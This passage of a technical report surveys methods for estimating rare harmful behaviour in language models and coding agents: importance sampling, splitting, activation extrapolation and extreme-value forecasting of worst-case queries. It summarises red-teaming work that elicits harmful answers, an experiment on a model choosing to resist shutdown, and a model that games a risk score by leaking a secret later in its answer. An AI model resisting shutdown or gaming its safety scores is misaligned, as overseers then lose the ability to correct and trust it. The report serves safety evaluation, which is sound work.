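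It makes sense to report the two groups separately. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 clean ordinary tasks only show that the failure rate among such tasks is below 6 in 10,000. The test measures the failures the company knows how to provoke, but leaves the company as uncertain about other failures as a small direct test would. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Q can be a mixture of several distributions, so the company could add a third group, made up of tasks with full disks, but only after someone has thought of that path to failure.

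The weights also magnify some false alarms. With the grader from the previous section, about five false alarms would fall on ordinary tasks. If left uncorrected, they would add 5 × 2 / 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, to an estimate that should be near one in a million. But reviewers would have only about 55 flags to check instead of 3,003.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same identity to a model's responses. They fix one query and estimate its elicitation probability, here the chance of a harmful response. The altered distribution is a deliberately less safe version of the same model. After drawing k responses from it, they calculate

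(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model classifies the response as harmful, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that exact response under the original and altered models. Suppose half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as probable under the altered model as under the original. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

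The ideal altered model would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original gives them. Every importance weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one response would be enough to calculate it exactly. Nobody can build that model without already knowing the probability, so Angell and colleagues search a family of altered models for the closest approximation. The least safe model isn't necessarily the best, because it may give harmful responses that the original would almost never give.

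Long responses make the weights unstable because each response's weight is a product of token ratios. If the ratios average 0.99 in one 200-token response and 0.95 in another, the weights differ by a factor of about 3,800. A few responses can then dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that pushing a model toward failure can also concentrate it on a few easily found failures, making estimates highly variable. Angell and colleagues reduce both problems by blending the altered model with the original. The blend can also still produce every response that the original could.

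Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small open models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also measured flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless but leading questions. For these behaviors, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most when the behavior was rarest.

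Testing one answer per request can miss harmful responses that appear with repeated sampling. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% produced at least one. Some of that increase may come from errors by the judge that labeled the responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 responses at random, about 63% of requests would have at least one response flagged as harmful, even if the model never produced one.

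The comparison can't confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. One harmful response in 10,000 samples is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful responses, which biases the comparison at the low end. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 samples. If it does, its estimated rate from direct sampling is at least ten times the true rate.

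This matters because some published estimates are far lower. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times higher. Direct sampling supports the high estimates for rewordings, but nothing comparable supports the 5 in a trillion. The altered model might have missed the harmful responses that Phi-4 was most likely to give. Whether or not it did, the rate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues apply extreme value methods to the rates for many queries to forecast the highest rate among new ones.

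The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into its estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it on fixed sets of queries, using models that give a single answer without reasoning first. Extending it to the coding agent looks possible in principle. Servers react the same way to the same command from either version of the agent, so the probabilities of their replies cancel out of the ratio. But the ratio for a task with 50 responses is the product of about 50 times as many token ratios as for a single response, so the importance weights would vary even more. The company would also need a safe place to run an agent it had deliberately made more destructive.

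### Random inputs and extrapolation from activations

Work on this problem in language models started with Wu and Hilton, who varied the input instead of the response. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and had each model always choose its most probable next token. They asked how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token.

In "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models", Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently so that the input distribution was exactly specified. They made eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. For each model and distribution, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and recorded how often the model output each token. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.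 Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would miss most of these tokens.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One chose the token at each input position separately, favoring tokens that raised the target token's score on average. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that gave the target a high score, so it could find combinations of tokens that affect the score only when they occur together.

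The other two methods used activation extrapolation. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing its output. The researchers recorded them on random inputs, fitted a distribution to them, and calculated how much of that distribution would produce the target token, so they did not need to find an input that causes the failure.

The better of these two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. Suppose a failure requires two independent conditions, each occurring in 1 in 1,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each condition will appear about 66 times, but there is only a 6% chance that both will appear in the same run. Combining parts across runs gives 65,536² pairs, of which about 66 × 66, or one in a million, meet both conditions. If the conditions tend to occur together, the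 estimate will be too low, as it is when an expert multiplies the probabilities of stages that aren't independent.

Both versions of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the simpler extrapolation method. The simpler method was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. The position-by-position version of importance sampling did better on smaller models and the random-walk version did better on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Wu and Hilton scored the methods after adjusting their estimates with a formula fitted to the known rates, partly because many estimates were zero. A company that doesn't know the true rate can't make that adjustment.

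Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which importance sampling is bound to fail. Suppose a model outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that code as zero. But if we treat the output as random, we can easily calculate the probability, which is 1 in 2^256. An agent that deleted backups only after reading a secret passphrase would be similarly hard to catch by searching for inputs that trigger the failure.

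This is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work was done, remains more interested in extrapolation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers could specify an input distribution broad enough to include every situation the model might encounter, then estimate its failure rate from its internals without finding an input that triggers a failure. This is still a hope, since the inputs in the experiments were strings of independent tokens and the "failure" was a single output token, which a simple filter could block.

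### Splitting a rare event into stages

Like decomposition, splitting multiplies the probabilities of several less rare stages, but it measures each probability instead of asking an expert to estimate it. It requires a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. For the coding agent, the score could be the number of files it deletes without approval, with 10,000 or more counting as a failure.

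The company first runs 1,000 random tasks and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those 100 scores becomes the threshold. The company then makes small random changes to the 100 tasks, keeping only variants that score at or above the threshold, until it has 1,000 tasks again. It keeps the top 100 of these and repeats the process. The changes have to follow the original input distribution, so that common kinds of tasks stay common among those above the threshold.

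| Stage | Tasks at this stage | Lowest score in the top tenth | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any task | 1 file | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | At least 1 file deleted | 30 files | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | At least 30 deleted | 600 files | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | At least 600 deleted | 10,000 files | 1 in 10,000 |

Since 100 tasks carry over from each stage, the procedure takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. If the tasks within a stage were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 runs to be as precise. Estimating a rate ten times lower takes one more stage of 900 runs, while direct sampling would need ten times as many runs as before.

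The tasks aren't independent, because many are variants of the same few ancestors, so the true error is larger. The score can also favor the wrong tasks in the early stages if the agent usually deletes backups in one step, without deleting other files first. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), efficiency depends strongly on where the thresholds are set. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) adds that copying the survivors and varying them often takes careful design.

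Three methods from 2026 apply this idea to language models. One passes activations inside the model through the stages, another passes whole prompts, and the third passes half-written responses.

### Stages inside the model

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to activations, using the same models, input distributions and reference rates as Wu and Hilton. Their method, GA-AMLS, scores each activation by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-ranked other token. The last stage ends when the target token ranks first. Between stages, the method shifts the activations slightly and rejects any shift that puts the score below the current threshold. It keeps the activations realistic by using a distribution fitted to activations from random inputs.

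Without an adjustment based on the known rates, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS came closer to the true rates on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

The best method depended on how errors were weighted. When the researchers' own loss function counted errors in either direction about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than GA-AMLS because it overestimated the probabilities. A company worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates, but it should know that the figure is cautious.

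The lowest reference rates are also imprecise. A token with a rate of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. This imprecision doesn't explain most of the methods' errors, which were much larger.

Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence rather than safety guarantees. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tails, and they trace some severe underestimates to this. The program may also reach activations that no text could produce. They tested the method only on these tiny models, with single tokens as the rare events.

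### Stages by severity of the response

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a splitting method that requires only the ability to send prompts and read the responses. Splitting has to make small changes to prompts while keeping track of how probable the prompts are, which is difficult. RARETRAP starts from 200 random numbers and turns them into a 40-token prompt using a fixed formula based on how a small "surrogate" model represents its vocabulary. A small change to the numbers gives a related prompt, and the probabilities follow from the distribution of the numbers.

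The researchers measured how often responses ran to at least 20,000 tokens and how often they became almost entirely repetitive. Both behaviors waste computing power but aren't dangerous in themselves. The researchers tested ten open-weight models for both behaviors and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for length only.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, for example, a tenth of the first responses had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds, each also reached by a tenth of responses, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the responses in the last stage reached 20,000. The estimate, from 3,700 runs, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. GPT-5.4's rate was about 1 in 76. Because both models ran with random sampling, a prompt could get through a stage partly by luck, which couldn't happen with the open models because they always chose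 the most probable token.

Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four configurations, running it five times on each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates they checked. The lowest estimate for any open-weight model in the main experiments was about 4 in 10,000, so the check probably didn't cover lower rates. They did not check the estimates for the commercial models this way.

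These rates are also a poor guide to real use, because the formula picks tokens by their position in the surrogate's vocabulary rather than by their meaning. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates more than 50-fold. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of repetitive responses was 1 in 20 with one surrogate and 1 in 1,100 with another. Eshra and colleagues say that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and that their figures don't estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. Researchers can still use the method to compare models if they keep the surrogate and settings the same.

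The factor of 1 in 10 can also be inaccurate when many responses have exactly the same length, because more than a tenth of them may be at the threshold. In one test of different settings, two successive thresholds were both 275 tokens, and the researchers reported no estimate for that configuration.

To use this approach for backup deletions, the company would need both a way to vary realistic tasks without distorting their frequencies and a score that leads toward deletion, neither of which RARETRAP's formula provides.

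### Stages in a half-written response

Weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physics, estimates the elicitation probability of one query by copying some partial responses and discarding others. Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026). The original model writes every token, so the method doesn't need an altered model.

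Suppose the program starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses them after a few tokens. Ten look as if they might turn harmful and 990 don't. The program draws 500 copies from each group and divides each group's total weight among its copies. Each suspicious copy now has a weight of 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002, and each of the others has 0.99 / 500, or 0.00198. The model continues writing all of them. If 5 suspicious copies turn harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. In practice, the program pauses and regroups several times.

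This estimate is correct on average no matter how the program forms the groups, but bad grouping can make individual estimates very unreliable. If one of the unpromising copies had turned harmful, it would have added 0.00198, about 20 times the whole estimate. The best results came from grouping responses by the model's activations early on, when there was little text to judge, and by a harmfulness score later.

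The lowest rate Liu and colleagues report for their main comparison was 1.24 in 100,000, the chance that a small story-writing model would continue one opening in a toxic way. This reference figure came from 1,048,576 direct samples, about 13 of which were toxic. One version of the new method gave 1.29 in 100,000, averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The two figures agree within 4% partly by luck, since the average had a standard error of about 25% and the reference figure was based on so few toxic stories.

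This version was also only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The standard deviation between runs was larger than the average estimate, so a company that ran it once could easily get an estimate that was far off. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, and random grouping was worse still.

Liu and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B on StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 samples per run. For three requests whose rates they had measured with 10,000 direct samples, the estimates were 14% to 26% off. But only one of those rates was as low as 1 in 400. The other two were around 3%, so direct sampling with the same budget would have produced dozens of harmful responses.

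In these tests, weighted ensemble sampling beat the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. However, for the two more common kinds of harm, the altered model used in the comparison gave harmful responses less often than the original model. The altered model is supposed to give them more often, so the result may reflect a poor setup more than a weakness of importance sampling.

Another experiment shows more convincingly how importance sampling misses failures. The researchers estimated the rate of very toxic stories, then widened the definition to include milder ones and reused the same samples. The reference rate for the wider definition was 28.9 in 100,000. Weighted ensemble sampling gave 28.5, while the method of Angell and colleagues gave 12.1 because its altered model had mostly produced very toxic stories. Altering the model again to fit the wider definition might have solved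 the problem, but only because the researchers knew the definition had changed.

The version that uses activations requires access to the model's internals. A company without that access could group responses by a harmfulness score alone, as long as it can pause and resume them, but its estimates would probably be less reliable.

### Choosing a method

Wu and Hilton's benchmark is the only test of any of these methods at probabilities near one in a billion, and it used single-token outputs from tiny models. For harmful or toxic responses, the methods have been checked only down to rates of about 1 in 80,000. None of the experiments measured destructive actions by an agent.

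For now, the company's best and simplest option is to test the agent with extra credential mismatches, full disks and other known triggers, and weight the results by how often each trigger appears in the logs. This requires no changes to the agent and no access to the model's internals. The separate bound from the ordinary tasks then shows how much risk from unknown triggers could remain.

| Method | What the rate describes | Access needed | Lowest rate checked | Main way of failing |
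|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | An input distribution | Model weights and input probabilities | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens | Finds no failing input and returns zero |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | An input distribution | Activations | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens | The fitted distribution is wrong for rare cases |
| Importance sampling over responses (Angell and colleagues) | One query | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | The altered model misses a kind of failure |
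| GA-AMLS (Parulekar and Liu) | An input distribution | Activations and the model's final layer | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens | The fitted distribution is wrong in the tails |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | An artificial input distribution | Prompts and responses only | Probably no lower than 4 in 10,000 | The prompts don't resemble real use |
| Weighted ensemble sampling (Liu and colleagues) | One query | Partial responses, plus activations for the best results | About 1 in 80,000 | Poor grouping makes single runs unreliable |

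## Forecasting the worst query at deployment scale

If a company has estimated the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries but expects 100 million in a year, some of the untested queries will probably be riskier than any it tested. In February 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed forecasting how much riskier by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in the test.

The method gets information even from queries that never produced a failure. If the coding agent completes two tasks safely, a pass-or-fail test records both as passes, even if the chance of a backup deletion was 1 in 10,000 in one task and 1 in a trillion in the other. The highest of these probabilities often account for much of the risk, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of queries because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually risky query.

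### What extreme value theory says

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central theorem concerns the highest of n independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit is one of three types. The Fréchet type arises from heavy tails, where very large values stay fairly common, and the Weibull type from distributions with a hard upper bound. The Gumbel type lies between them and covers tails that thin out roughly exponentially, so each equal step up makes a value rarer by about the same factor.

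Probabilities have a hard upper limit of 1, so the Anthropic method first converts each elicitation probability p to a score with no limit in either direction:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37. The method assumes that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, so that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises.

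The Anthropic researchers justify this assumption by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls predictably with more training. The analogy doesn't prove anything about elicitation probabilities, so the evidence for the straight line has to come from experiments.

### Fitting the line and extending it

The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw m queries at random from the input distribution and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
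2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair the i-th highest with i / (m + 1), the estimated share of all queries that score higher.
4. Fit the line log(share) = a × ψ + b to these ten points by least squares.
5. For n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b) / a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability: p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Step 5 corrects a sign error in the published formula. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred the shares in step 3 from a published graph because the original text doesn't give them.

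In an invented example, the company estimates the probability of a backup deletion for each of 999 tasks. The ten highest, in deletions per million runs of the same task, are 100, 50, 40, 25, 20, 18, 15, 12, 11 and 10. The fitted line has a = −10.19 and b = −29.52. For a million tasks, log n is 13.82, so the forecast score is −1.54 and the forecast probability is 0.94%.

| Number of tasks | Forecast for the riskiest task |
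|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 350 |
| 1 million | 1 in 110 |
| 100 million | 1 in 20 |

Strictly, each forecast is the level that one task in n exceeds, and the actual maximum will vary around it by chance. The line is also sensitive to individual points. If the highest of the ten probabilities had been 200 per million instead of 100, the forecast for 100 million tasks would have been 13% instead of 5%.

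### Three forecasts from one line

The same line can be used to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, as in the table. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the invented example, about 87 of the 100 million tasks would have more than a 1% chance of a deletion, and almost certainly none would have more than a 50% chance.

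Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The Anthropic researchers forecast the worst query at deployment scale by simulating n elicitation probabilities. They use the measured values for the common range and the fitted line for anything rarer.

The question at the end of the first section was what share of the year's tasks will be failures. Worst-query risk doesn't measure that share, since a single task with a 5% chance of a deletion adds only 0.05 to the expected number of deletions. Aggregate risk comes closer but gives the company almost no information at this volume, since at least one deletion is almost certain even at a failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

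The company should instead average the simulated probabilities. Suppose the 999 tested tasks average 0.65 in a million. According to the fitted line, the riskiest 0.1% of tasks add about 0.36 in a million. The failure rate is then about one in a million, or 100 deletions a year, and more than a third of it comes from the extrapolated part of the line. The method doesn't provide the probability that the rate exceeds one in a million, which was also part of the question. The researchers list uncertainty estimates as future work.

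### Measuring probabilities too small to count

Getting the ten probabilities in the example by repeated sampling would take about a billion runs, because a task with a deletion probability of 1 in 100,000 needs about a million runs to produce ten deletions, and there are 999 tasks to measure. Direct sampling needs far fewer runs to bound the failure rate at one in a million.

In most of its experiments, Anthropic wrote one short sentence of harmful instructions for each dangerous substance and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to the sentence's tokens, instead of counting harmful answers. This takes one pass through the model and works however small the result is. The researchers also measured the probability of a single key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Those values are higher, but they apply to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

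A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of one sentence understates the probability of a harmful answer, perhaps by a lot. The two probabilities may also have differently shaped tails. Angell and colleagues call such sentences handcrafted proxies and suggest using their own importance sampling estimates instead. Parulekar and Liu likewise suggest using their splitting method to produce inputs to the forecast, though they haven't tested the combination.

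The company could compute the probability that the coding agent issues a particular deletion command when it encounters an error. This would miss other commands that delete the same files, and deletions that follow a different sequence of steps.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The misuse experiments covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract dangerous information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

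The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, by generating about 100,000 versions for ordinary uses such as sales or medicine. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set. It therefore extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

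| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line did better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Anthropic also reports that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. A company that makes one forecast can't tell which group its forecast is in. Forecasts improved with more data, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000, which Anthropic's summary highlights, came within a factor of ten.

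Forecasts were also more accurate when the probabilities were high. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers 100 to 500 times per query and counted those containing the key word. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But 100 samples can't reveal probabilities much below 1%, so this experiment is weak evidence about rarer behavior. For the worst system prompt on a single multiple-choice question, the error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecast.

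The largest gap between evaluation and deployment in the worst-query tests was from 100 queries to 90,000, or about three orders of magnitude. The aggregate-risk tests went up to 500,000 queries but reused the same 100,000, so the extra queries added no new extremes. The gap from 999 tasks to 100 million is five orders of magnitude. To stay within the tested range, the company would have to estimate elicitation probabilities for about 100,000 tasks.

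### Tails that bend

Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight over such a distance. Normal and log-normal distributions both have maxima of the Gumbel type, but their tails curve on these axes. The forecast is too low when the tail is heavier than the line implies and too high when it is lighter.

The forecast is biased upward even when the tail is perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that when deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast equals the maximum expected from 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment will have. This bias may help explain why Anthropic's worst-query forecasts for misuse were too low only 34% of the time.

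Checking which of the three types the tail belongs to is an obvious precaution, but it takes far more than ten data points. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of models' responses to thousands of prompts and estimated the tail's shape parameter, which is zero for the Gumbel type, positive for heavy tails and negative for bounded ones. With 2,000 prompts, which put 100 responses in the tail, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the parameter by 0.28, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The fit to the smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

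Zhou also found that raw toxicity scores, which can't exceed 1, falsely appeared to have heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the shape parameters for four models were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates tails close to the Gumbel type or slightly lighter. This mildly supports using the straight line, though Zhou measured the toxicity of single responses, not elicitation probabilities.

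### A trigger missing from the evaluation

A more serious problem arises when the dangerous tasks form a separate group. Suppose, as in the first section, that 1 task in 10,000 runs into a credential mismatch, and the agent deletes backups in 1 of every 100 mismatches. All other tasks are extremely safe. The company's 999 test tasks include no mismatches, and their ten highest probabilities lie exactly on a line from 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 1 trillion.

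Extending that line to 100 million tasks gives a worst-query risk of about 1 in 110 million. But the year's tasks will include about 10,000 mismatches, each with a 1% chance that the agent deletes a backup, so it will delete about 100 backups. The forecast for the worst task is too low by a factor of about a million. Checking the fit could not have revealed this error, because the points fit the line perfectly.

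Let ε be the share of tasks with the trigger. The probability that the evaluation contains none of them while deployment contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n] ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε))

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 100 million tasks in deployment, the second factor is practically 1.

| Tasks in the evaluation | Chance that it contains no mismatch |
|---|---|
| 999 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
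| 30,000 | 5% |

One mismatch in the evaluation isn't enough for a good forecast either, because the line would then pass through one point from the dangerous group and nine from the safe one, and its slope would depend heavily on chance. An evaluation would need about 100,000 tasks to include ten mismatches on average. If the trigger occurred in only 1 task in 10 million, even an evaluation of that size would miss it 99% of the time, though customers would encounter it about ten times a year.

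Testing known triggers separately doesn't help with unknown ones, and a smooth line through safe tasks provides no evidence that none exist.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found large underestimates on real prompts. They used 85,601 user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to 44 prompts at a time. For all eleven models they tested, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, by factors of 5 to 246 at each model's worst size. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast. The evaluation sets were less than half as large as Anthropic's smallest, and picking each model's worst size makes the errors look larger. But the prompts came from real users and contained no planted triggers.

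### Customers who change their behavior

The forecast also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. Near-duplicate queries break this assumption. If the ten riskiest test tasks are all variants of one task, the line describes that task rather than the range of customers' work.

A change in the mix of queries can be worse. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and tried to extract it with several families of prompts. When the evaluation contained only the mildest family and deployment contained the others, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the average squared error more than quadrupled.

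The Anthropic researchers didn't test such shifts, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, so the riskiest query may arrive thousands of times instead of once. The company's question excludes deliberate provocation, but ordinary customers adapt too, and may give the agent longer tasks and wider permissions as they come to trust it. The researchers suggest updating the forecast during deployment and treating the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning signal. For the coding agent, that would mean regularly estimating deletion probabilities for a fresh sample of customers' tasks.

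### Later uses of the idea

Angell and colleagues tested forecasting using estimated probabilities of actual harmful responses. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and used a random 30% of these 7,725 queries as the evaluation set. From it they predicted the chance that the worst of n new queries would exceed a given probability of a harmful response. The predictions matched the remaining 70%, which served as the deployment set, well. This was a much easier test than Anthropic's, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and rewordings of the same request could appear in both. They discuss extreme value theory, but their calculation uses only the observed distribution, so it would give zero probability to any query riskier than the worst one in the evaluation set.

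The misuse experiments would be difficult to replicate exactly because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, doing so would require releasing potentially dangerous material. They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

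After the first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left 79 of 80 ordinary answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer answers from one trained model and found no leaks. But they tested only the kinds of prompts that appeared in training, so the method offers no protection against a trigger nobody thought to include.

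## Testing whether small-probability estimates are any good

Once customers' tasks are finished, the company can score earlier estimates of the agent's failure rate against what happened. Forecasting researchers do this with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The most familiar, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast p by its squared error, (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

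Some plausible scores aren't proper. Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a gambling score, in which forecasters bet against one another. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that under this score a forecast can score better on average than the true probability, and that the direction of the bias depends on which other forecasts are included.

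### Why squared error fails

Suppose one engineer estimates the agent's failure rate at 1 in 1,000, another estimates it at 1 in a million, and one of them is exactly right. If the true rate is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score (p − q)² higher, and so worse, than a perfect forecast. The difference is about one in a million per task whichever engineer is wrong. But if the company runs 100 million tasks a year and wrongly relies on the lower estimate, it will expect 100 deletions and get 100,000.

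A forecast of zero can even score better under squared error than a small overestimate. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. On average, zero gets a better Brier score than 1 in 400, although 1 in 400 is only 2.5 times too high and zero rules out something that does happen. Serafini and colleagues add that for any event with a probability below one half, zero beats every forecast more than twice the true probability. Jewson wants meteorologists to abandon the Brier score. The score is still proper, since the true probability would beat both forecasts on average, but in practice nobody knows the true probability and the company has to choose between two wrong forecasts.

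The logarithmic score measures errors differently. The penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the expected cost of a wrong forecast, compared with a perfect one, is

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

| True rate | Forecast | Extra squared error per task | Extra log penalty per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
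| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

In the first row, the optimist's penalty for each deletion is 13.8, compared with 6.9 for a forecast of 1 in 1,000. Deletions happen once in 1,000 tasks, so the difference of 6.9 averages 0.0069 per task. From this we subtract about 0.001, because the optimist's penalty is lower by that much on tasks without a deletion. In the second row, deletions are so rare that nearly all of the pessimist's extra penalty is the 0.001 added for each task without one.

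The log score can penalize overestimates more than underestimates. If the true rate is one in a million, forecasting 1 in 1,000 instead of the true rate loses 168 times as many points on average as forecasting 1 in a billion, though both are off by a factor of 1,000. The low forecast scores worse than the true rate only when a deletion happens, which is about once in a million tasks.

Under the log score, a forecast of zero gets a perfect score until the first deletion and an infinite penalty afterward, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) both recommend the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. A company can keep scores finite by refusing forecasts below some floor. With a floor of 1 in a trillion, the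 largest penalty for a deletion is 27.6.

### How many cases it takes

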